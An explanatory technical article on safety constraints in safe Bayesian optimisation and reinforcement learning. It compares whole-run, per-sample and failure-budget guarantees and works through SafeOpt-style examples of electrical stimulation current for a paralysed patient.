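# Hard and per-sample probabilistic safety constraints in safe learning, and their cost in samples

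## Learning by trial when some trials are unsafe

Safe learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that must learn by trial and error when a bad trial could harm, for example, a patient, a robot or a chemical plant. The designer can impose a hard constraint, under which no trial may be unsafe, or require only that each trial be safe with a probability above a chosen threshold. The weaker constraint allows the system to try more settings, so it may find a good one sooner, but the designer has to accept that some trials will be unsafe. Much of the research on this trade-off belongs to Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding a system's best setting from a small number of trials when each takes a lot of time or money.

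Electrical stimulation of the spinal cord is a good example. Surgeons implant an array of electrodes over the cord of a paralysed patient, and the right pattern of current can bring back some use of the muscles. That pattern is hard to find because electrode placement, frequency, intensity, pulse width and waveform all matter, according to *Stimulation parameters of epidural spinal cord stimulation for functional recovery*. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues*, a review of stimulator design, calls the huge number of combinations a "parameter explosion". Some combinations are also dangerous. In neurostimulation generally, slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure, according to *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, and sensitivity differs between patients, so one patient's safe limits do not apply to the next.

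Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, gave part of this choice to an algorithm. A tetraplegic patient completed 564 gripping trials with a 32-channel electrode over 10 weeks. The algorithm, StageOpt, chose the electrode patterns using comparisons between trials instead of absolute scores, while the researchers searched frequency and amplitude exhaustively over a narrow range. StageOpt never tried an unsafe pattern, and after about 400 trials its patterns outperformed the physicians' best choice. Results from one patient are limited evidence about the therapy in general, though Wei, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems*, later ran a similar search with a paraplegic patient. The number of samples matters because the patient completed only about eight trials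 a day, so a method that needed a hundred fewer would have spared the patient nearly two weeks of trials.

### The problem in symbols

Let x stand for a setting, here an electrode pattern. An unknown function f(x) measures how well the setting works, and an unknown safety function g(x) measures how far it is on the right side of the safety limit, so that x is safe when g(x) is at least 0. A sample is one trial of the real system at a chosen x, and it returns noisy readings of f and g. In the form that Wei and colleagues use, the task is:

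maximise f(xₜ) subject to g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t ≥ 1,

where xₜ is the setting of the t-th sample. The zero is only a convention. If a pain score must stay below 4, then g(x) is 4 minus the pain score at x.

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, first posed the problem with a single function f and counted a setting as safe if f stayed above a threshold. This works when a bad result and a harmful result are the same thing. It works less well for the gripping patient, because grip strength and comfort are different quantities on different scales, so the 2018 work separates f from g.

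Nobody can solve this problem without further assumptions. With no information about g, an algorithm has no safe place to start and no basis for treating any untried setting as safe. The methods therefore assume that the designer already knows at least one safe setting, called the seed, and that similar settings give similar results. Physicians work in much the same way when they start from an established therapy and vary it a little at a time.

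### Bayesian optimisation as a loop

Bayesian optimisation repeats four steps until the budget of samples runs out:

1. Fit a probability model of the unknown function to all the readings so far.
2. Use the model to choose the next setting.
3. Sample the real system there.
4. Add the new reading to the data.

Bayesian optimisation uses a lot of computation to choose each trial so that it needs fewer of them. This makes sense when a trial takes up a patient's time or wears out a robot. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026) estimates that tuning a machine's controller this way takes perhaps tens of experiments, while deep reinforcement learning (training a neural network by trial and reward) typically takes millions of interactions. The comparison somewhat favours Bayesian optimisation, which needs so few experiments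 because engineers have already fixed the controller's structure and left typically fewer than ten numbers to tune.

Step 2 relies on an acquisition function, a formula that scores each candidate setting by how useful a sample there would be. The algorithm samples wherever the score is highest. *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* (Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues, 2009) explains why two simple scores work poorly. An algorithm that always samples where the predicted value of f is highest tends to settle on a minor peak near its first samples. One that always samples where the prediction is least certain maps the whole function, including large regions where the maximum cannot be. The paper's rule, GP-UCB, adds the predicted value to a multiple of the uncertainty, so a setting scores well if its predicted value is high or if too little is known to rule it out. Another popular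 score, expected improvement, is the average amount by which a new sample would exceed the best one so far.

None of these scores accounts for harm. The usual way to make the loop safe is to fit a second model, for g, and maximise the acquisition function only over the estimated safe set, the settings the algorithm may currently sample. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, which extends the 2015 method to several safety functions, explains that the algorithm must then re-estimate this set after every evaluation and use samples both to enlarge it and to search inside it.

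### Gaussian processes

The model in step 1 is nearly always a Gaussian process (GP), which is a probability distribution over functions. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) formally defines a GP as a collection of random values, one for each setting, such that the values at any finite group of settings have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel specify the prior, which is the distribution before any data come in. Most users set the mean function to zero everywhere. The kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the function's values at x and x′.

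The kernel is where the assumption about similar settings enters. A common choice, and the one that Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, work with, is the squared exponential kernel:

k(x, x′) = v · exp( −(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²) )

Here v is the prior variance of the function at any setting, and ℓ is the length scale, the distance over which its values stay related. The correlation between two settings is 0.61 when they are one length scale apart, 0.14 at two and 0.01 at three. A long length scale therefore describes a smooth function, where one sample is informative over a wide area, and a short one describes a function that can rise and fall quickly. When x has several components, each can have its own length scale. Most users estimate these numbers from the data as they go, by finding the values that make the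 readings most probable. Stenger and colleagues caution that the estimates can be poor while readings are few, which is a particular problem for a safe method.

Conditioning the prior on the readings gives the posterior, which is again a GP. With a zero prior mean, its mean μ(x) and standard deviation σ(x) follow from two formulas:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + s²I)⁻¹ k(x)

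In these formulas, y is the list of readings, s² is the variance of the measurement noise and I is the identity matrix. K is the matrix of covariances between the settings already sampled, and k(x) is the list of covariances between x and each of those settings. The mean is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights that approach zero as x moves far from the data. The variance is the prior variance minus the reduction due to the samples. The readings y do not appear in the second formula, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on where the samples lie, not on the values measured there.

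Most of the theory relies on two estimates computed from μ and σ. The optimistic estimate of a function at x is μ(x) + βσ(x), and the pessimistic estimate is μ(x) − βσ(x). The confidence multiplier β is the number of standard deviations added or subtracted. GP-UCB uses the optimistic estimate of f to look for good settings (Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier as √β). How cautious the algorithm is depends on which estimate it uses for g.

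### One reading, worked through

Suppose x is a single number, the stimulation current in milliamps. The model for g has prior mean 0, prior variance 1 and a length scale of 1 mA, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. The only trial so far, at 3 mA, gave a safety reading of 1.5.

With a single observation the matrix K shrinks to the number 1, and the formulas become μ(x) = 1.5c / 1.01 and σ²(x) = 1 − c² / 1.01, where c is the covariance between x and 3 mA. At 4 mA, one length scale away, c is 0.607. That gives a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.80. With β = 2 the estimates at four currents are:

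| Current | μ | σ | Pessimistic, μ − 2σ | Optimistic, μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 mA | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.68 |
| 3.5 mA | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 2.27 |
| 4.0 mA | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.69 | 2.50 |
| 5.0 mA | 0.20 | 0.99 | −1.78 | 2.18 |

After one good reading, an algorithm that requires a pessimistic estimate of at least 0 may try currents up to about 3.66 mA, while one that requires only an optimistic estimate of at least 0 may try any current. The pessimistic rule excludes 4 mA even though, under the model, the probability that g is positive there is about 87%.

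Which settings pass also depends heavily on the length scale. Doubling it to 2 mA raises the pessimistic limit from 3.66 to 4.32 mA with no new data. Before the first reading, the pessimistic estimate is −2 everywhere, so no setting would pass, which is why the algorithm needs a seed.

This model gives 2.5 mA and 3.5 mA exactly the same figures because it doesn't account for more current being riskier. A designer who knows this can build it into the prior mean. *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition* (Li, Toussaint and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system whose central region is safe, where the prior mean for the safety function can be positive at the centre and fall below zero towards the edges.

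The theory also uses information gain, which measures how much a set of readings reduces the uncertainty about the unknown function. For a GP it equals ½ log det(I + K/s²). The maximum information gain, γ_T, is the most that any T samples could provide, so it measures how much there is to learn. In the example, the first reading gains 2.31 (in natural logarithms). Repeating the trial at 3 mA would add only 0.34, while a trial at 10 mA, too far from the first for that reading to be informative, would add another 2.31. The most informative samples are often the ones whose safety is least certain.

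### Safe optimisation, constrained optimisation and safe active learning

Constrained Bayesian optimisation requires only the final answer to satisfy the constraint, while safe optimisation requires every sample to satisfy it. The two are easy to confuse because both maximise an unknown f subject to an unknown g being at least 0, and both usually fit a GP to each function. *A human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization framework for constraint-aware bioprocess development* (2026) attributes the difference mainly to when safety must hold. Stenger and colleagues complain that earlier reviews tend to overlook such variants or conflate them. The notation adds to the confusion. The displayed formula in the StageOpt work is the ordinary constrained one, with no subscript t, and the requirement that every sample be safe appears in the sentence before it.

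A standard constrained method multiplies the expected improvement at x by the probability that x satisfies the constraint. This lowers the score of risky settings without ruling them out, so a large enough expected improvement can outweigh a low probability of safety. Until it has found one acceptable setting, such a method often just samples wherever that probability is highest. This is fine for many purposes, such as developing a bioprocess, where a trial batch that misses its quality limits is normally just wasted. It is not fine when an unsafe trial could leave a patient in pain.

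The two problems can also have different answers. A constrained search can jump across a band of unsafe settings to find the best safe setting on the far side, but a safe search has to work outwards from its seed through settings already judged safe. Sui and colleagues note that a safe search is not guaranteed to find the true optimum if the region around it is cut off from the seed. Requiring safety during the search can therefore lead to a worse final answer, which more samples will not necessarily improve. An intermediate version of the problem sets a failure budget, which lets the search break the constraint a limited number of times.

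Safe active learning also requires samples to be safe, but its goal is an accurate model of the system over the whole range of safe settings, rather than a single best setting. In *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes*, Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues (2015) had in mind combustion engines and gas turbines, which engineers need to model without driving them into a critical state. Sampling where σ(x) is largest spreads samples too widely for optimisation, but it suits this goal. In the formulation of Tebbe and colleagues, the algorithm follows this rule among the settings whose probability of being unsafe is below a small limit. Safe optimisation uses the same kind of test to decide whether a setting may be tried, so results about that test are useful for both.

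The engine example is a high-pressure fuel-injection system in which the pressure must stay below a critical threshold. The controls move along a continuous ramp from one operating point to the next, so a single trial passes through many settings, all of which must be safe.

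## What a safety guarantee can promise

The strictest safety guarantee is that no sample will ever be unsafe. An algorithm that relies on a Gaussian process cannot guarantee this and still explore, because a Gaussian distribution has tails that give every untried setting some probability, however small, of being unsafe. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2018), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, note that requiring 100% safety would keep their algorithm inside its initial safe area, while requiring 0% would lead to many violations. Designers therefore settle for a weaker guarantee.

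The table lists the main forms of guarantee, roughly from strictest to loosest. T is the number of samples in the run, U is the number of unsafe ones, and x̂ is the setting the algorithm recommends at the end.

| Guarantee | Formula |
|---|---|
| No unsafe sample ever | g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t |
| Whole-run guarantee | P( g(xₜ) ≥ 0 for every t ≤ T ) ≥ 1 − δ |
| Per-sample threshold | P( g(xₜ) ≥ 0, given the data before t ) ≥ α, for each t |
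| Tolerated violation rate | U / T ≤ ρ |
| Failure budget | U ≤ B |
| Bound on cumulative violation | Σ max(0, −g(xₜ)) ≤ a chosen limit |
| Safe final answer | g(x̂) ≥ 0 |

The order is approximate because it depends on the numbers. A budget of B failures is the same as a violation rate of B/T, and a budget of zero is as strict as the guarantee in the first row.

Certainty is possible if the designer knows firm limits on the noise and on how fast g can change. Suppose a trial at 3 mA gives a safety reading of 1.5, the noise never exceeds 0.1, and g cannot fall by more than 1 per milliamp. Then every current up to 4.4 mA is safe. LoSBO, an algorithm by Fiedler and colleagues, relies on a known limit on how fast g can change. The conclusion is only as certain as the limits, and in most applications nobody knows them exactly. With noisy data, a hard constraint usually means the whole-run guarantee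 in the second row.

Noise also weakens the looser guarantees, which allow some unsafe samples. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out that an algorithm with noiseless safety readings can count its violations and so keep the fraction of unsafe samples, U/T, at or below ρ with certainty. With noisy readings, it cannot determine for certain which samples were unsafe, so the strongest guarantee it can offer is P(U/T ≤ ρ) ≥ 1 − δ.

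The last row is the ordinary constrained problem. Reinforcement learning has a similar split. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) separates algorithms that guarantee safety during training from those that aim for it only after training has converged. The first group typically constrains every step, while the second mostly limits the total cost over many steps.

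### From one sample to a whole run

Suppose each sample is safe with probability at least 0.95. Over 100 samples, the expected number of failures is at most 100 × 0.05 = 5, whether or not the failures depend on one another, because expected values add. The chance of a run with no failures can be much lower than 95%. If failures are independent, it is only guaranteed to be at least 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%.

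| Per-sample α | Expected failures in 100, at most | Chance of none, if independent | Chance of none, guaranteed without independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 0% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.9995 | 0.05 | 95% | 95% |

The last column comes from the union bound. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so a designer who wants a 95% whole-run guarantee over 100 samples can require each sample to be safe with probability 0.9995, since 100 × 0.0005 = 0.05.

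Independence is a milder assumption here than it looks, because a per-sample threshold applies to each sample given the data so far. If those data show exactly which earlier samples were safe, the probability that all 100 samples are safe is a product of 100 factors, each at least 0.95. It is therefore at least 0.6%, and exactly that if the algorithm always samples right at its threshold. A real run may do better, since samples well inside the estimated safe set are safe with probability above α. But an algorithm that chooses samples for the information they give will tend to sample near the threshold.

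For the tetraplegic patient who completed 564 gripping trials, requiring each trial to be safe with probability 0.95 would have allowed about 28 unsafe trials on average. Guaranteeing with 95% probability that every trial was safe would have required a safety probability of about 0.99991 for each trial.

Zimmer and colleagues turn the union bound into a rule for safe active learning. Each of their trials is a trajectory, such as one of the fuel-injection ramps described earlier. To make the next N trajectories all safe with probability at least 1 − δ, their theorem gives each one a failure allowance of δ/N. The algorithm may run a trajectory only if

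P( g ≥ 0 at every setting on the trajectory, given the data so far ) > 1 − δ/N.

The proof adds up N allowed failure probabilities of δ/N to get δ. It assumes that the GP's predicted uncertainty is correct, so that g lies within two standard deviations of the predicted mean about 95% of the time, and within any other number of standard deviations as often as a normal distribution implies.

The rule is easy to apply but very demanding. With δ = 0.05 and the 250 ramps of the fuel-system experiment, each ramp would have to be safe with probability 0.9998. In their comparison, Zimmer and colleagues allowed each ramp a failure probability of at least 0.5. Such a loose setting is easier to accept because the physical system interrupts a ramp when the pressure passes its limit.

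Requiring each sample to be safe with probability α doesn't guarantee that at most a fraction 1 − α of the samples in a run will be unsafe, either. If α = 0.95 and samples fail independently with a probability of exactly 5%, more than 5 of 100 samples will be unsafe in about 38% of runs. A designer who wants 95% confidence that a run of 100 samples will stay within the allowed violation rate would have to tolerate a rate of ρ = 0.09.

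Similar conversions hold in reinforcement learning, where the steps of one trajectory take the place of samples. Wachi and colleagues use the union bound to show that the probability of entering an unsafe state at least once is at most the expected number of unsafe states. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds this bound into the cost function. Over a trajectory of T+1 states, each unsafe state has cost 1 − δ/(T+1) and each safe state has cost −δ/(T+1). Without discounting, the expected total cost is at most 0 exactly when the expected number of unsafe states is at most δ, so the probability of entering any unsafe state during the trajectory is then also at most δ.

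The converse does not hold, because a policy can meet the probability guarantee and still violate the cost constraint. Suppose 4% of trajectories enter unsafe states, and each of those spends 10 steps there. The chance of any failure is 4%, within a limit of 5%, but the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.4, eight times the 0.05 that the cost constraint allows.

A limit on expected cost can also be too weak. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) warns that a policy with a small expected cost may still have a non-negligible probability of unsafe trajectories. For example, if a slight violation costs 0.01, a policy with an expected cost of 0.01 could violate the constraint once in every trajectory.

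### Spending a budget of failures

Some failures are only a nuisance. An industrial drill may break a few bits while an algorithm learns to drill faster, and somebody may have to reset a pole-balancing cart by hand if its controller is unstable. Marco, von Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Excursion Search for Constrained Bayesian Optimization under a Limited Budget of Failures*, use these examples to argue that a fully cautious method misses an opportunity, since it cannot reach better safe regions that are disconnected from its starting point. Ordinary constrained methods have the opposite fault of not limiting how often they fail.

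Their algorithm takes a budget of B failures and T samples and adjusts the per-sample threshold αₜ as the run goes on. It works with zₜ, the number of standard deviations that corresponds to αₜ under a normal distribution, and updates it after every sample:

zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + (z_safe − zₜ) · Fₜ/Bₜ + (z_risk − zₜ) · Bₜ/(2Tₜ)

Here Fₜ is 1 if the latest sample failed and 0 otherwise, Bₜ is the number of failures still allowed, and Tₜ is the number of samples left. z_safe corresponds to a threshold of 0.99 and z_risk to 0.01. The middle term acts only after a failure, and raises the threshold sharply when few more failures are allowed. The last term lowers the threshold steadily, and faster when many failures are still allowed per remaining sample.

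With a budget of 10 failures over 100 samples and a starting threshold of 0.10, a failure on the first sample raises the threshold only to about 0.18. If the threshold has reached 0.50 and a failure leaves only one more in the budget for the remaining 50 samples, the threshold jumps to 0.99. Whenever αₜ is 0.5 or lower, the algorithm drops the threshold test and just multiplies its acquisition function by the probability of safety. It also doesn't need a safe seed.

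Marco and colleagues tested the method on a six-dimensional benchmark with B = 10 and T = 100. It completed 90 safe samples on average, against 68 and 61 for two standard constrained methods, which stopped when they had used up their allowed failures. Its final result fell short of the optimum by 0.09 on average, against 0.33 and 0.14, though the difference between 0.09 and 0.14 is small compared with the spread between runs. On a ten-dimensional benchmark the shortfalls were 0.70, 0.75 and 0.74, so managing the failure budget made little difference to the final result.

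The budget is a target, not a proven limit. Once the algorithm has used up its allowed failures, it keeps sampling with a threshold of 0.99. If 40 samples remain and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of exceeding the budget is about a third.

Counting violations also gives small and large ones the same weight. *VABO* (2021) replaces the count with a user-defined violation cost, so that a large violation can use up more of the budget than a small one. With a zero budget, the method is close to safe optimisation, and with an infinite budget it is ordinary constrained optimisation.

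Cumulative violation is a simpler way to measure severity. *No-Regret Constrained Bayesian Optimization of Noisy and Expensive Hybrid Models* (2023) defines a violation for each step and studies the total over the run. *Constrained Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization through Optimistic Constraints Estimation* (2024) proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the total after T samples grows no faster than √(T · ln T · γ_T), where γ_T is the maximum information gain. If γ_T grows slowly enough, the average violation per sample shrinks towards zero.

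This guarantee gives little protection to people affected by early samples. In that proof, the limit on each violation is roughly proportional to the model's uncertainty at the chosen setting, which is usually largest at the start. The total violation may also keep growing throughout the run.

### What the probability is over

Two papers can both describe a method as safe with probability 0.95 and mean different things, because they can disagree about what is random.

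In the frequentist reading, g is fixed but unknown, and only the data are random. Fiedler and colleagues stress that this is the setting of SafeOpt, the 2015 algorithm of Sui and colleagues. A 95% whole-run guarantee then means that if the entire run were repeated many times on the same patient with fresh measurement noise, at least 95% of the runs would contain no unsafe sample. This must hold for every g that satisfies the assumptions.

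In the Bayesian interpretation, the data are fixed and g is uncertain. The probability is a degree of belief, spread over all the functions that could have produced the data. A per-sample threshold computed from a GP posterior is Bayesian, and so is the whole-run guarantee of Zimmer and colleagues, because it adds up posterior probabilities.

The stimulation model with one reading shows how far apart the two can be. After a safety reading of 1.5 at 3 mA, the posterior probability that 4 mA is safe is 87%, so a threshold of 0.8 lets the algorithm try it. Suppose this patient's true g is 1.5 at 3 mA and −0.3 at 4 mA. If the experiment is repeated with fresh noise, the reading at 3 mA will nearly always fall between 1.3 and 1.7, so the algorithm will nearly always allow 4 mA even though it is unsafe for this patient.

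The Bayesian figure is correct on average, because among many patients whose safety functions follow the prior and who give that first reading, about 87% would be safe at 4 mA. For this patient, however, the failure rate is close to 100%. A frequentist guarantee has to hold for atypical patients like this one too.

A third meaning applies when the system itself behaves randomly, as in the constrained problem that Stenger and colleagues describe. Because of disturbances, the same controller may overshoot its limit on one run and not on the next, so the designer requires it to stay within the limit with probability α. More data will reduce the uncertainty about g but will not remove the disturbances.

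Phase I cancer trials combine two of these meanings. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose that causes unacceptable toxicity in a target proportion of patients. Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander (2017), in *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach*, study a method that gives the next patient the dose whose posterior probability of exceeding that maximum equals a preset bound. The bound is a Bayesian per-sample threshold, but the maximum is defined by a frequency among patients, so some patients could suffer unacceptable toxicity even from a dose known to be below it.

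### Severity and irreversibility

A per-sample threshold limits how often g falls below 0, but not how far. Majumdar and Pavone make this objection in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (2017) to chance constraints, the general name for limits on the probability of crossing a threshold. They consider such limits suitable for yes-or-no events such as a collision, but not for outcomes that cover a range.

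Finance has two measures that make the difference precise. Value at risk at level 5% is the loss that an outcome exceeds with probability at most 5%. If the loss is −g, requiring g ≥ 0 with probability 0.95 means requiring a value at risk of at most 0. Conditional value at risk is the average loss within the worst 5%, and Majumdar and Pavone describe it as a measure of "how bad is bad". Banking regulators switched from the first measure to the second for market risk in 2014.

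The omission matters especially for Gaussian processes. Two settings can both just meet a 0.95 threshold when one is near the data, with σ = 0.1, and the other is far away, with σ = 1. In the worst 5% of cases, g falls below 0 by an average of 0.04 at the first setting and 0.42 at the second. Both count as equally safe under the threshold, although a failure at the second would on average be ten times as large.

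A probability threshold also does not distinguish temporary from permanent harm. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, contrast a room that reaches 26 °C instead of 23 °C with an aircraft that crashes. The room can cool down again. A standard optimiser counts the fuel saved on flights that crashed, although it makes no sense to do so.

In their smallest example, one action has zero cost and is always unsafe, while the other has a cost of 1 and is safe half the time. If the designer requires only a 25% probability of safety, the lowest-cost policy chooses each action with equal probability and is safe exactly 25% of the time, the minimum allowed. Always choosing the second action would raise the probability of safety to 50%, but it would also double the expected cost.

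Schmid and colleagues remove this incentive by minimising only the cost of the trajectories that stay safe. In a simulated delivery task with a required success rate of 60%, the standard policy sometimes gave up on the delivery to save energy and otherwise took a long, safe route. Their version reduced the average cost of successful deliveries from 21.8 to 19.7. Failed runs may have a higher cost under this version, so it is acceptable only if that cost is irrelevant.

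### Matching the guarantee to the harm

If a crash would destroy the robot, the designer needs a whole-run guarantee with a small δ. In a planned run of 100 samples with a 5% failure rate per sample, the first crash would come on average at about the 20th sample and end the run. Fiedler and colleagues place harm to patients in the same category. For systems that cannot recover by themselves, Wachi and colleagues mention a further requirement that the algorithm be able to return to its initial safe state.

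A failure budget works well when a failed run wastes an hour, because the designer can decide how many hours to lose. *Robot Learning with Crash Constraints* (2020) studies failures of this milder kind, with a four-legged robot that learns to jump. A crash there shows only that the robot failed, so a designer can count crashes but cannot add up their severity, and so cannot bound cumulative violation. A tolerated failure rate is more convenient when nobody knows in advance how long the search will last. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that tests candidate drugs and wants few of them to have side effects.

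If trials that violate the constraint do no harm, only the final answer needs to be safe. In one of Marco and colleagues' experiments, a compressed neural network had to fit into 15 kB. A network that was too large wasted about 25 minutes of computing, so a designer with time to spare could ignore violations until the end.

Discomfort in a patient is harder to classify, since it varies in degree and usually passes. A per-sample threshold keeps it infrequent, and a bound on cumulative violation also accounts for its intensity. But in a plain sum, ten mild pains equal one that is ten times as strong, and a patient may well disagree. A violation penalty that rises steeply with intensity, as *VABO* permits, would better reflect what the patient cares about. The same stimulation trial might also risk a seizure, for which none of these looser forms is appropriate. The designer can then use two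 safety functions, with a whole-run guarantee for the seizure and a looser one for the discomfort.

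## How algorithms keep every sample safe

Most optimisation algorithms that aim for a whole-run guarantee derive from SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. SafeOpt samples only from its estimated safe set, so a run is safe as long as that set contains only safe settings.

The designer supplies a finite list of candidate settings, a seed set S₀, a kernel and a Lipschitz constant L, which is the most g can change per unit of distance between two settings.

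### One round of SafeOpt

The original version uses a single function as both f and g, so a setting is safe if its score is at least 0 and the goal is the highest score. Write ℓ(x) for the pessimistic estimate and u(x) for the optimistic one. Each round has five steps:

1. Update ℓ and u from the latest readings. SafeOpt keeps the highest ℓ and the lowest u it has computed so far for each setting, so a setting never loses its safe status.
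2. Enlarge the safe set. A setting x′ joins if some x already in the set satisfies ℓ(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0, where d is the distance between them.
3. Find the possible maximisers, the safe settings whose u(x) is at least as high as the best ℓ in the safe set. Any other setting must score worse than one already found.
4. Find the expanders, the safe settings that might enlarge the set. A setting x is an expander if u(x) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ 0 for some x′ outside the set.
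5. Among all possible maximisers and expanders, sample the setting with the widest gap between u and ℓ.

Step 2 is pessimistic because a setting is classified as safe only if the worst plausible value of g at a neighbour guarantees the setting's safety. Step 4 is optimistic because a neighbour is worth testing if the best plausible value of g there would guarantee it.

A simpler rule leaves out the expanders and samples the safe setting with the highest u. Sui and colleagues tested this rule, which they call Safe-UCB, on 100 random functions with 100 seeds each. SafeOpt found better settings on average over 100 trials. Safe-UCB sometimes got stuck at a local peak because it ignored low-scoring settings at the border of the safe set, even though sampling them would have expanded the set.

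### Three trials on one dial

The stimulation model from earlier had a length scale of 1 mA, a noise standard deviation of 0.1 and a first reading of 1.5 at the seed current of 3 mA. The candidates are the currents from 0.5 to 10 mA in steps of 0.5 mA, with L = 1 per milliamp and, for now, β = 2.

After the first reading, ℓ(3) is 1.29. The Lipschitz condition therefore guarantees that every current within 1.29 mA of 3 mA is safe, and the safe set grows from one candidate to the five between 2 and 4 mA inclusive. Each of the five is both a possible maximiser and an expander. The estimates at 2 and 4 mA tie for the most uncertain. Suppose SafeOpt breaks the tie by choosing 4 mA and gets a reading of 0.6.

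| Trial | Current | Reading | Safe set afterwards | Possible maximisers | Expanders | Next current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 mA | 1.5 | 2.0–4.0 mA | 2.0–4.0 mA | 2.0–4.0 mA | 4.0 mA |
| 2 | 4.0 mA | 0.6 | 2.0–4.0 mA | 2.0–3.5 mA | 2.0–4.0 mA | 2.0 mA |
| 3 | 2.0 mA | 2.0 | 0.5–4.0 mA | 0.5–2.5 mA | 2.5–4.0 mA | 0.5 mA |

The second trial adds nothing to the safe set because the pessimistic estimate at 4 mA is now 0.41, which guarantees safety only up to 4.41 mA, just short of the next candidate. The trial does rule out 4 mA as the best setting. In the third trial, a high score at 2 mA guarantees that every lower current in the range is safe. The fourth trial tests 0.5 mA, the most uncertain of the remaining candidates.

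After the third trial, the GP's pessimistic estimate at 0.5 mA is −1.26, so a rule based on the GP alone would not allow that current. The Lipschitz condition allows it only because the designer assumed that g changes by at most L = 1 per milliamp. With L = 2, the first reading would have added only 2.5 and 3.5 mA. If g changes faster than L, the algorithm can sample an unsafe setting even when its GP estimates are correct.

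Many users would rather not guess L. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) does not use L and instead allows any setting whose own pessimistic estimate is at least 0. *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* proves that this version keeps the whole-run safety guarantee, but notes that without L it is harder to prove the search will explore everything it could safely reach.

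### The multiplier that the proof needs

A guarantee for the whole run requires β to be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, g lies between ℓ and u at every setting in every round. Because the guarantee is frequentist, the proof must assume some limit on how irregular g can be.

The limit is a bound B on the norm of g in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions that the kernel defines. The norm is large when a function takes large values or changes quickly relative to the length scale. With the kernel in the example, a function that equals 1 at two settings half a length scale apart can have a norm as low as 1.03, while one that equals 1 at the first setting and −1 at the second has a norm of at least 4.1.

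In their 2018 work on StageOpt, Sui and colleagues use this multiplier, based on a 2017 result by Chowdhury and Gopalan:

βₜ = B + R · √( 2(γₜ₋₁ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) )

Here R measures the size of the noise and γₜ₋₁ is the maximum information gain from t − 1 samples. The second term is never negative, so a norm bound of B = 10 makes β at least 10. More data does not reduce B, because B bounds the function's norm, which does not depend on the samples.

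Fiedler and colleagues use a variant that replaces the maximum information gain with the gain from the actual readings. In the example, with B = 10 and δ = 0.05, it gives

β = 10 + √( 2 × 2.31 + 2 × ln 20 ) = 13.3

after the first reading. The pessimistic estimate at 3 mA falls from 1.29 to 0.17, and the safe set does not grow at all. Eight readings at 3 mA, averaging 1.5, would be needed to reach the range from 2 to 4 mA that a single reading opened up with β = 2.

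Most of this caution comes from the norm bound B. With B = 10, reducing the failure probability δ from 0.05 to 0.001 would raise β only from 13.3 to 14.3.

The formula in the 2015 paper is far more conservative. It sets βₜ = 2B + 300γₜ ln³(t/δ), but there B bounds the squared norm and the multiplier is √βₜ. For the same function and δ = 0.05, the multiplier would be about 137 on the first trial. Most implementations fix the multiplier at 2 or 3, which *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints* describes as roughly bounding the failure probability of each sample instead of the whole run.

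Choosing a very large B does not solve the problem, because the search may then get stuck at its seed, as Fiedler and colleagues point out. They also know of no practical way to work out B from what an engineer understands about a system. Their LoSBO algorithm avoids the norm by judging safety only from the known limits on the noise and on the rate of change. The multiplier then affects where the algorithm looks but not safety. However, there is no proof that LoSBO will explore the whole reachable region.

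### What the theorem promises

Sui and colleagues prove in 2015 that, with probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never samples an unsafe setting and, after at most t* samples, can name a setting within ε of the best one it could safely reach. The setting it names is the one with the highest pessimistic estimate. With β as the multiplier itself, t* is the smallest whole number that satisfies

t* / (β² · γ) ≥ C · (N + 1) / ε², where C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/s²).

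β and γ are evaluated at t*. N is the number of candidates the algorithm could reach from the seed if it knew g exactly, ε is the desired accuracy, and s² is the noise variance.

The proof divides the run into stages that end whenever the safe set grows. While the set stays the same, the widest gap between u and ℓ among the candidates for sampling is at most √(Cβ²γ/n) after n samples, so every gap shrinks to ε within about Cβ²γ/ε² samples. By then, at least one new setting has joined the safe set or there is nothing left to add. In the worst case settings join one at a time, so the bound is the number of samples per stage times the number of reachable settings.

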